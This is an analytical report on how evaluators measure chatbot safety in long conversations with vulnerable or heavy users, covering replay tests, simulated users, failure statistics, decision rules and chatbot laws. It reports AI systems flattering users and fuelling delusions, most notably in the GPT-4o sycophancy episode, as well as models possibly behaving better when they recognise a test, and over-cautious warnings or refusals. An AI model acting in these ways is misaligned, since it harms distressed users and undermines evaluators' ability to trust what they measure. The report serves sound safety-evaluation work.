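Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same approach with WildChat. They randomly sampled about 100,000 of its conversations and had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They then used an automatic judge to grade the replies and compared the results with rates in OpenAI's own traffic.

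WildChat worked better than one might expect of data from 2023 and 2024. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. In about 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to spot a large difference between models in everyday chat.

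It is much less suitable for studying heavy use. About 67% of the conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The researchers also sampled conversations instead of user messages and regenerated only the last reply, so a conversation of 200 turns counted no more than a greeting. People who agreed to publish their chats may also have avoided the subjects that matter most here. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections with longer conversations and several sessions from the same person.

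### Continuing difficult conversations

An evaluator can replay only conversations that have already become difficult, instead of sampling traffic uniformly. Anthropic published results from such a test in December 2025, in which newer models continued real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button. It also published results from two other tests on suicide and self-harm. One gives Claude a single invented message, and the other uses a multi-turn conversation to check, for example, whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

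| Model | Appropriate replies to one message with clear risk | Appropriate responses in multi-turn scenarios | Appropriate continuations of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models look almost equally safe on the single-message test. Opus 4.1 scores less than two percentage points below the others on that test, but 55 points below Opus 4.5 when continuing real conversations. An evaluator who saw only the single-message results would have missed most of the improvement between generations, or most of the danger in keeping the older model.

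The three tests use different situations and standards, so the table doesn't show that length alone makes Claude less safe. An evaluator could measure the effect of length by placing the same final request after histories of zero, 10, 50 and 100 turns. Any change in the failure rate would then come from the history.

The multi-turn test also appears to be small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports scores of 82% for that model, with a margin of error of 11 points, and 86% for Opus 4.5, with a margin of 10. If these are 95% margins, the test has fewer than 50 scenarios. Anthropic therefore treats the differences between its recent models as within the margin of error. The single-message score for Opus 4.6 is much more precise, at 99.75% with a margin of 0.12 points, but that test is less informative about long conversations.

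Small changes to a model can also change the results a lot. Anthropic first published a score of 70% for Opus 4.5 on continuing real conversations, then corrected it to 91% because the lower figure came from an earlier version of the same model. Someone checking a provider's verdict should therefore ask whether users have the version that was tested.

Anthropic's experts also found faults in Opus 4.6 that a grader could easily miss by checking only whether replies referred users to help. The model gave inaccurate information about helplines' confidentiality policies. In conversations about eating disorders, it often recommended a US helpline that had been disconnected since 2023.

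Results for flattery and excessive agreement differed sharply between two tests. When Anthropic had one model play a user for dozens of exchanges while another graded Claude's replies, the three 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for flattery and for encouraging delusions. But when Anthropic asked them to continue older real conversations in which Claude might have been too agreeable, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%.

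The low percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not select these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. The company attributes Haiku's better result to training that encouraged it to push back, sometimes more than users liked. Still, an evaluator who ran only the simulated conversations would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### OpenAI's long-conversation tests

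OpenAI built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, choosing those in which its models were more likely to fail. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on them. In a chart in its announcement, which covers conversations requesting instructions for self-harm or suicide, the updated GPT-5 stays safer as conversations get longer.

The announcement does not specify whether 95% is a share of replies or of whole conversations. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, someone who asks for the same dangerous information ten times in one conversation has about a 40% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply. If the figure refers to whole conversations, that person's risk is 5%.

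OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports on a different set of tests, in which early messages change the meaning of a later request. Within one long conversation, the model's "safe-response performance" rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, it rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

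OpenAI did not publish the scores behind these gains. A 50% rise could mean that safe responses went from 40% to 60%, which would remove a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which would remove three-quarters. Because a score can't exceed 100%, the earlier self-harm score was at most about 67%, or at most 50% if OpenAI meant percentage points. So before the update, the model failed in at least a third of the self-harm scenarios, even though OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability on another set of long conversations seven months earlier.

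Tests across conversations fill a gap left by most of the other methods, which treat each conversation in isolation. OpenAI, for example, uses "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that a separate model writes and the system keeps for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, these notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Testing only isolated conversations would not show whether the notes help or what happens when one is wrong.

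### Histories written by another model

In Anthropic's replay test, a newer model continues conversations in which an older Claude wrote the earlier replies, some of them inappropriate. The new model reads those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving, and presents the result as a measure of how well the new model recovers. The test does not measure how often conversations would have reached that point if the new model had written all the replies.

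A low score may therefore understate how well a model would have handled the conversation from the beginning. But deployed models do sometimes take over conversations that another model started. OpenAI switches some sensitive conversations to a safer model partway through, and users may return to an old conversation after a provider has changed the default model. A provider needs to know how well the new model handles both cases, and for someone in crisis on the day of the change, how well the model recovers may matter most.

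Williams and colleagues measured how much the older history matters in ordinary traffic. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and from its own period, using the same test environment for both. The largest difference for any kind of misbehaviour was a factor of about 2.5. That difference includes any change in what users talked about, so the effect of the older model's replies alone is uncertain. The effect could also be much larger in a conversation of 500 messages, or between models further apart than these two.

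An evaluator can learn more by starting the replay at several points in the same conversation. If the new model does well from the tenth message but badly from the hundredth, it probably has trouble recovering from a bad history. If it does badly from the tenth, the older model's later replies can't be the cause. Replays from early points are more useful if the conversation then continues for many turns. But the real user's next messages no longer fit once the model has answered differently, so a person or a program has to play the user.

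### Simulated users

Tests with simulated users usually involve three models. One plays a person with a given history and state of mind, the model under test replies, and a third grades the conversation. Because the simulated user responds to the tested model's replies, the test can show gradual changes that a single regenerated reply can't. It also lets researchers study dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk. *Lost in Delusion* and *SimAI* both use simulated vulnerable users.

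Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates tests of this kind over many turns and can compare models from different companies. It checks for a wide range of misconduct, including deception and help with misuse. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to 10,000 WildChat conversations. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

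This could mean that brief public chats reveal a general tendency that also shows up in high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll offer a more cautious reading, in which common faults such as invented facts and weak handling of uncertainty largely determine Petri's overall score. They don't know which reading is right. If the second is, an overall score from long simulated conversations has the same dilution problem as an average over traffic. An evaluator interested in heavy use should look at the separate score for encouraging delusions.

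Simulated users may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the result. A language model playing someone with psychosis may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would, or accept sensible advice too readily. It isn't sleep-deprived, and it can't return the next evening with the same belief unless the test includes several sessions. These differences could make the tested model look safer than it is. An adversarial simulation could make it look more dangerous than it is, because the simulated user pushes towards failure more persistently than most people would.

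The tested model may also recognise an artificial conversation and behave better than it would with a real person. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records as real use or tests, it labelled about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations. Those evaluations were mostly coding tasks, exam questions and invented scenarios about misconduct, and were often recognisable from obvious features of their format. A simulated user in distress might be harder to recognise, but evaluators should check this before relying on the scores.

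In the same study, the researchers also tested whether simulated software tools looked realistic. They showed a model a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the model mistook the simulation for the real version only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code and examples of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. Clinicians or a model could judge pairs of real and simulated user messages in the same way.

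A simulated user could pass such a test by writing messages that look real, yet still react unrealistically to a good or bad reply. An evaluator could check reactions by starting a simulation partway through a donated conversation, keeping the chatbot's actual next reply, and comparing the simulated user's answer with what the real person wrote. The evaluator would need many conversations to learn whether simulated users calm down, escalate or leave about as often as real ones.

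### A test built from 18 people's logs

DelusionEval builds its test of long conversations from the logs of 18 real users rather than an invented one. Like the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, these logs can include odd phrasing, sudden changes of subject and beliefs that develop over months, which someone writing test scenarios might not think to include.

However, 18 people are a very small sample. If conversations from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number from 18 people would provide no more information than 90 independent conversations. A model that handled all 18 people's histories well could still fail about 15% of people at risk of delusions, even if the 18 were a random sample of such people, which is unlikely.

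A provider could also raise its model's score on a public test of this kind by training on similar logs, without doing much to help users with different delusions. DelusionEval is therefore better at revealing a failure than at ruling one out. A model that repeatedly endorses these users' delusions has a problem that the provider should fix, even if nobody can calculate how many users it affects.

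### Conversation length in system cards

Companies publish many of these results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI published its October 2025 chart of safety over long conversations in an announcement instead. A similar chart in each system card would show how far into a conversation a model begins to fail. Anthropic's cards divide results into single-turn and multi-turn tests, which gives only two points on such a chart.

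Even separating single-turn from multi-turn results can be informative. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, released in July, behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, but that its replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

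OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI tested the model with and without information about earlier conversations, and reports significant gains on every test set. The card also gives separate results for users under 18, with the teenage protections switched on, and eating disorders are among the areas with the largest gains there.

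The same card has a section on mental health tests with adversarial simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, have one too, and also include a test called MentalHealthBench. For deliberate attacks over several turns, OpenAI reports Astra's success by the number of attempts the attacker gets, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. Reporting mental health results by number of turns would be just as useful, because a heavy user also gives the model many chances to fail.

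The newest models are Claude Fable 5.2, announced on November 9 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and those in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. Someone checking either company's safety verdict should look for failure rates at several conversation lengths and the number of conversations each rate is based on, and ask the company for any that are missing.

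They should also check which safeguards were active. Anthropic ran its December 2025 tests without claude.ai's standing instructions, and OpenAI runs its tests on difficult real conversations without the safeguards outside the model. Testing this way makes models easier to compare but does not show how safe the product is. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the claude.ai instructions had largely fixed the problem. A companion app built on either model would not get those instructions automatically, so its users could still be at risk.

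### From test scores to expected failures

A model's failure rate on a difficult test can differ greatly from its rate of unsafe replies in use, as OpenAI's figures for four versions of GPT-5 show, and neither is a rate of harm to users. Williams and colleagues report both the share of challenging self-harm prompts that received an unsafe reply and the rate of unsafe self-harm replies in real traffic.

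| Model | Unsafe replies to challenging self-harm prompts | Unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

For GPT-5, the rate on the test was about 900 times the rate in traffic. For GPT-5.4 it was about 350 times, so no single conversion factor works for both. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the test rate fell by 72% and the traffic rate by 26%. The traffic rates are based on few replies, about ten for GPT-5.2 and 26 for GPT-5.4, so the 26% drop might be due to chance.

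OpenAI's October 2025 results have a similar pattern. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and related problems, the updated GPT-5 cut the share of replies that broke company policy from 73% to 8%. That is a fall of 89%, compared with the company's estimate of 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the fall was 94% on the test and an estimated 80% in traffic. For self-harm, it was 61% on the test and an estimated 65% in traffic. A provider that expected its traffic to improve as much as its results on a difficult test would often have been too optimistic.

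Part of the reason may be how companies choose difficult cases. Suppose an old model has the same 20% chance of replying unsafely to each of 10,000 messages, and an evaluator keeps the 2,000 on which it failed. A new model that is no better will fail on about 400 of them. If the evaluator compares that with the old model's recorded replies, failures will seem to have fallen by 80%. Running both models again on the same messages prevents this mistake. But if the old model has persistent weaknesses, the set will still be full of messages that expose them, and may contain none that expose the new model's weaknesses.

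Williams and colleagues tried to convert scores on challenging prompts into real rates. For each kind of banned content, they fitted a line through the results of three earlier models:

log(rate in traffic) = α × log(failure rate on challenging prompts) + β

They then entered GPT-5.4's score. For self-harm, this predicted 4.5 unsafe replies per 100,000, closer to the actual 3.7 than the simulation's 5.5. For non-violent crime, it predicted 0.7 when the actual rate was 11.4. Each line was fitted to only three points, so the good result for self-harm could easily be luck.

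A more direct approach is to use telemetry to count how often each kind of situation occurs in a stratum, and tests to measure how the model handles it:

expected failures = sum over situations of (number of conversations × failure rate on tests of that situation)

Suppose reviewers find that 10% of the 5,000 heavy-use conversations in the invented population involve a user whose false belief or distress is growing. In long test conversations of this kind, the current model fails 20% of the time and its replacement fails 28% of the time. If neither model fails in the other 4,500 conversations, the expected number of failures is 500 × 20% = 100 for the current model and 500 × 28% = 140 for the replacement. Applying the 20% rate to all 5,000 heavy-use conversations would incorrectly predict 1,000 failures for the current model.

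The calculation works only if the tests represent those 500 conversations. If the evaluator chose the worst examples, 20% is too high. Splitting the situation into milder and more severe versions and counting each in telemetry reduces this error. The other 4,500 conversations need their own random sample, since a failure rate of 0.5% among them would add more than 20 failures.

Small test sets give imprecise failure estimates. With 50 independent scenarios, a 20% failure rate has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the current model's expected failures could be from 45 to 155, a range that includes the replacement's 140. With 500 scenarios, the range narrows to between about 82 and 118.

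The evaluator can also check the tests by comparing the current model's predicted failures with those in telemetry. Suppose the tests predict 100 failures but a weighted sample of real heavy use suggests only 40. The evaluator could multiply the 140 failures predicted for the replacement by 0.4 and expect 56. This assumes that the tests exaggerate both models' failures to the same degree. OpenAI's self-harm figures give little reason to rely on that assumption, so the evaluator needs to sample heavy use again after release to measure the new model's actual failures.

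## From estimates to a safety judgement

Once an evaluator has estimated how many failures to expect in each stratum, the provider has to decide whether to release the model or, if it is already deployed, keep it running. That decision also depends on how bad each kind of failure is and how much extra risk it is fair to put on a few people, so better data alone isn't enough to make it.

### Two kinds of weight

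Statisticians who know the sampling design will calculate the same sampling weights, but reasonable people can disagree about how much each failure should count (its severity weight), even after reading every conversation.

An evaluator who needs both a sampling weight and a harm weight multiplies them. Suppose the evaluator decides that a heavy-use failure in the invented population matters ten times as much as an ordinary one. With the equal-allocation sample's weights of 199 and 1, each ordinary failure adds 199 × 1 to the total, and each heavy-use failure adds 1 × 10. The current model's expected total is 0.5 × 199 + 100 × 10, or 1,099.5. One unit is the harm of one ordinary failure.

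Someone who forgets the sampling weights and compares raw counts in effect gives heavy-use failures a severity weight of 199. The replacement model would then look about 40% worse than the current one. That conclusion may be right, but it would depend on a severity weight that nobody had justified.

Severity weights make more sense for kinds of failure than for strata, since a wrong spreadsheet formula does a heavy user no more damage than it does anyone else. Suppose 90 of the 100 heavy-use failures are minor and count as 1 each, while the other 10 reinforce a delusion or help with self-harm and count as 100 each. The average weight of a heavy-use failure is then 10.9. But this average depends on very few conversations, and if chance had produced 7 or 13 serious failures instead of 10, the average would have been about 8 or 14.

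### The break-even weight

The table gives the weighted totals for the two models, with an ordinary failure always counting as 1.

| Severity weight of a heavy-use failure | Current model | Replacement | Replacement compared with current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 149.5 | 119.75 | 20% better |
| 1 | 199.5 | 189.75 | 5% better |
| 1.24 | about 224 | about 224 | equal |
| 10 | 1,099.5 | 1,449.75 | 32% worse |
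| 100 | 10,099.5 | 14,049.75 | 39% worse |

The verdict changes where the extra heavy-use failures exactly cancel the ordinary failures that the replacement avoids:

break-even weight = fall in ordinary failures / rise in heavy-use failures = 49.75 / 40 = 1.24

A provider can choose severity weights to get any answer it likes. This is a good reason not to trust a weighted total published on its own, because the provider may have tried several sets of weights first. If the provider also publishes the break-even weight, readers can apply their own values. Here, anyone who thinks a heavy-use failure is at least a quarter worse than an ordinary one should prefer the current model. To defend the replacement, the provider would have to argue that the two kinds of failure are about equally bad.

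The choice of weight also affects the comparison less than the objection suggests. No weight can make the replacement look more than 40% worse, and if it failed less often in both strata, no weight could make it look worse at all. A plain count of failures also depends on a choice of weight, since it gives every failure a weight of 1.

The break-even weight is often a rough estimate. With 5,000 heavy-use labels for each model, the 95% range for the rise in heavy-use failures is about 10 to 70 per million conversations. Even if the evaluator knew the fall in ordinary failures exactly, the break-even could be from 0.7 to 5. In practice they would know it poorly, because nearly half the time neither model's sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations would contain a failure. The rule of three would then allow a fall of up to about 600 per million. With a rise of 40 in heavy-use failures, the break-even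 could be as high as 15. The provider should publish the range for the break-even. Someone who gives heavy-use failures a weight of 3 would need more data before choosing a model, while someone who gives them a weight of 100 would not.

### Three decision rules

A provider could choose the model with the lowest total weighted harm. If the weights are right, this does the least damage overall, and it counts small gains for many people against large losses for a few. At a weight of 10, the provider would keep the current model. But the rule allows a provider to make heavy users worse off for other people's benefit. Even at that weight, eliminating every ordinary failure would justify almost ten extra heavy-use failures. The rule also only compares models, so a provider following it would choose the better of two even when both are unacceptable.

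Setting a maximum failure rate for every stratum avoids that problem. If the limits were 0.02% for ordinary use and 2.5% for heavy use, the current model would pass and the replacement would fail. Everyone gets a minimum level of protection, however small their group, and an outsider with the data can check the result. Choosing the limits is still a value judgement. With a limit of 3% for heavy use, both models would pass, and the rule would give no reason to prefer either.

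A fixed limit can also keep a worse model in use. If the current model failed in 5% of heavy-use conversations and its replacement in 2.8%, a limit of 2.5% would block the replacement, and people would be left with the current model unless the provider withdrew it too. The provider also needs to allow for sampling error. A failure rate of 2% measured on 1,000 conversations has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the true rate could exceed 2.5%.

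The provider could instead require that no stratum do worse than under the previous model. This would block the replacement without anyone choosing severity weights or limits. The argument for this rule is that heavy users already rely on the product and did not agree to more risk so that other people could get slightly better answers. However, the rule only compares the new model with the previous one, so if the previous model failed in 20% of crisis conversations, a new one that failed in 19% would pass. A slightly higher failure rate in one small group could also block a model that is much safer for nearly everyone.

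Comparing each model only with the one before it can also miss a slow decline. If the heavy-use failure rate rose by 0.2 percentage points with each of four releases, it would go from 2% to 2.8%, but no single increase would stand out. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to increase between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that Claude users had rated. They could not tell whether this reflected changes in the models, the users, or the kind of person who leaves a rating. Running the same older model on the same conversations as each new release would help separate these explanations.

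The rules work better together. A provider could reject any model that exceeds the harm limit in any stratum, choose the remaining model with the lowest weighted harm, and investigate any stratum that seems to have got worse before releasing the model. Heavy users would have a guaranteed minimum level of safety, and a small rise in harm in one group would not automatically block a large improvement elsewhere.

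### The cost of showing that no group is worse off

To apply the rule that no stratum may get worse, the evaluator needs enough conversations to notice if one does. The number needed from each model to detect a change from a failure rate of *p*₁ to *p*₂ is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For a rise from 2% to 2.8%, the formula gives about 5,700 heavy-use conversations per model. Since heavy use is 0.5% of traffic, an evaluator who sampled at random would have to label about 1.15 million conversations per model to get that many.

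Clustering raises the number further. With 20 conversations from each user and a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator would need about 27,500 conversations from nearly 1,400 users. Smaller changes also take far more data. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2% would take about 81,000 independent conversations per model.

The most serious failures are the hardest to compare this way. If only one heavy-use failure in 100 is severe, the evaluator would need about 590,000 heavy-use conversations per model to detect a rise from 0.02% to 0.028%. Tests on difficult conversations need far fewer. If the current model fails 20% of them and the replacement fails 28%, about 440 independent scenarios per model are enough, but the evaluator then has to show that the scenarios resemble real use.

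A provider can also pass too easily by collecting too little data. With 50 heavy-use labels per model, it would have less than a 5% chance of detecting the rise to 2.8%, and could truthfully report no significant increase. The remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, as medical researchers do in non-inferiority trials. The provider decides in advance on the largest rise it would tolerate, such as half a percentage point, and releases the model only if the data rule out anything larger. If both models really failed 2% of the time, the provider would need about 9,700 conversations from each for an 80% chance of passing, with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model that was half a point worse.

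Testing many strata separately makes false alarms more likely. With 16 strata and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 56% chance that at least one will seem worse when nothing has changed. It would be sensible to name in advance a few strata whose results can block a release, and to treat an apparent worsening in any other as a reason to collect more data.

### What a failure count leaves out

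An unsafe reply doesn't always lead to harm, and some people who come to harm after receiving one would have come to harm anyway. Suppose 1,000 people in crisis talk to a chatbot. Without it, ten of them would have attempted suicide. The chatbot dissuades three of the ten but encourages an attempt by someone who would not otherwise have made one, so there are eight attempts instead of ten. A count of failures includes the one person it harmed but not the three it helped.

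When a provider is choosing between two models for the same users, harm that would happen under either model cancels out. That harm matters much more when someone is deciding whether vulnerable people should have access to a chatbot at all. Even if the chatbot helps more people than it hurts, the people it harms have a legitimate complaint, especially if a safer model was available.

There is some evidence of benefits. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial of American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which symptoms fell significantly more among people who used a therapy chatbot than among those on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, and a chatbot designed for therapy may be much safer than a general-purpose one. Still, an evaluator who counts harm to heavy users should also look for benefits to them, for example by labelling replies that persuade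 someone to call a friend or a doctor. Thumbs-up ratings are not a reliable measure of benefit, because users gave above-average approval to conversations with potential for disempowerment.

Lawmakers have also had to consider what people would lose if a product were restricted. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the bots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might unintentionally become a total ban for minors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026). Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for safeguards that target documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools. Neither argument includes a number that could go into a weighted total,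 but both are reasons to count withdrawing a product as a harm.

Over-cautious replies are easier to count. Suppose a change to the replacement model would eliminate its 40 extra heavy-use failures but add an unnecessary crisis warning to 1% of ordinary conversations, such as a novelist's question about poison. The change would add 9,950 unnecessary warnings, or about 249 for each failure avoided. Most people would probably accept that trade-off if the failures were serious and the warning were a single line. They might not if the model refused to help, or if people in distress learned to hide how they felt because they kept getting the same crisis line number. Like the break-even weight, a published ratio would let readers judge for themselves.

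### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how favourable overall results outweighed testers' doubts when the company reviewed an update to GPT-4o. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

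Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it, judging by aggregate measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not yet brought its research on emotional reliance into the release process.

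OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first post about the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

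The episode doesn't prove that the update mostly harmed heavy users. OpenAI did not publish failure rates by level of use, and the problem was apparently common enough for the company to recognise within a weekend. Splitting the A/B test by level of use might not have revealed the problem, since heavy users may have enjoyed the flattery as much as other users did. The ratings measured whether people liked the replies, so changing the sample or the weights could not have made them a measure of safety.

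The testers' doubts also look more persuasive in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers have had similar doubts about models that turned out to be fine. If they have them about every other release, letting any doubt block a launch would hold back many models that are fine. It would be better to run a quick test of the specific concern. By the formula above, about 200 replies from each version would be enough to detect a rise in sycophantic replies from 10% to 20%.

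OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Those tests would be more likely to catch a similar update, but only if someone has decided in advance what result is bad enough to stop a release.

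### What companies must report

Outsiders will soon get some figures by law, but not the ones they would need to check a safety judgement. By September 2026, 12 US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer them to crisis services.

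California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also requires an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) covers it alongside the Oregon and Washington laws, which require almost the same statistic.

| State | Figure the company must disclose | Where it appears | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Crisis referral notifications in the previous calendar year | Report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online | Reports from July 1, 2027 |
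| Oregon | Crisis referrals in the previous calendar year | Public report on a website by December 31 each year | Law takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Washington | Crisis referral notifications in the previous calendar year | The company's website and app | Law takes effect January 1, 2027 |

In all three states, the total counts referrals, so it measures neither how common suicidal thoughts are among users nor how often the model fails. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each of those had been a referral notification, he alone would have added as much to the annual total as more than 100 people who each received one.

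A higher number of referrals could be good or bad news. The number will rise if more users are in distress, if the company gains users or improves its detection, or if the chatbot starts referring novelists who are only writing about suicide. It will fall if the chatbot stops referring people who need help. Suppose one company's chatbot refers users to help in all 100,000 conversations where they express suicidal thoughts, and another's does so in only a fifth of 500,000 such conversations. Both companies would report 100,000 referrals.

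An earlier version of the California bill would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It would also have required regular third-party audits, with a published summary. The final law contains neither requirement. It requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but limits the report to the number of referrals and a description of their protocols, so a company could have a good estimate of prevalence and leave it out.

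Laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies' protocols to include escalation for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, the people whose experiences are hidden in averages. To identify them, a company presumably has to link at least some of a user's messages over time. It could then easily publish how many users had their cases escalated and how the chatbot responded to them, but the report required in Oregon has to include only total referrals and the protocol.

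The laws also differ in which products they cover. Gluck notes that the California and Washington definitions depend on what a chatbot can do, so they may include general-purpose assistants. Oregon's definition is narrower and requires features such as unprompted questions about emotional topics. A general-purpose chatbot might therefore have to report in one state but not another. These rules may still improve, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states this year.

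### What regulators and auditors can see

Regulators can demand much more information than companies give the public. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after releasing chatbots (FTC, 2025). It also asked how they make money from engagement. The orders are part of a study without a specific law enforcement purpose. They could reveal how the companies judge safety, but they focus on minors, so distressed adults who use chatbots heavily may get less attention.

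The commission has since opened a separate investigation, and in October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It is reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Incident records will help investigators find out what went wrong in particular cases, but like the lawsuits, they can't provide a failure rate on their own.

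California has gone further on children's use with a law named after Adam Raine, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires safety plans (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies must also alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The time limits will make heavy use a weaker marker of distress among minors.

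A mid-2026 version of the bill, as summarised by CalMatters, also called for independent child safety audits. The lead auditor would certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the state's attorney general could obtain the report for cause but would have to keep it confidential. The audit would check whether the company had adopted and followed the required policies, so a company could pass even if its model failed in 2.8% of heavy-use conversations, unless the policies set a limit on failures.

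Auditors also need to know which conversations come from the same person. Privacy rules limited even Sharma and colleagues, whose team included Anthropic staff, to single transcripts. A provider could instead give auditors a table with one row for each sampled conversation, containing a random code for the user, the stratum, the chance of selection, the date and the label. Auditors could then recalculate every published rate and its margin of error, and see how many people the failures affected. To check the provider's judgement of what counts as a failure, they would also need to read some of the conversations under strict controls, including some that the provider had labelled safe.

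### What a credible report should disclose

A provider can publish most of what readers need as totals, without releasing anyone's conversations. A credible safety report should include:

- the exact model version, the dates, and the safeguards that were active
- which products, languages and users the data leave out, and roughly what share of use they represent
- the definition of a failure, the unit of count, and the cut-offs for each stratum, with the date the provider fixed them
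- the numbers of users, conversations, labels and failures in each stratum, with margins of error that allow for several conversations from one person
- how the provider found rare cases, how often its classifiers and human reviewers were wrong, and what turned up in a random sample of unflagged conversations
- failure rates in tests at several conversation lengths, and the number of independent scenarios behind each rate
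- the severity weights, who chose them, and the break-even weight with its range
- the decision rule, the largest rise in failures the provider would tolerate, and the smallest rise its sample could reliably detect
- the number of over-cautious replies, and any evidence of benefits to heavy users
- any serious doubts that testers raised before release, and what the provider did about them
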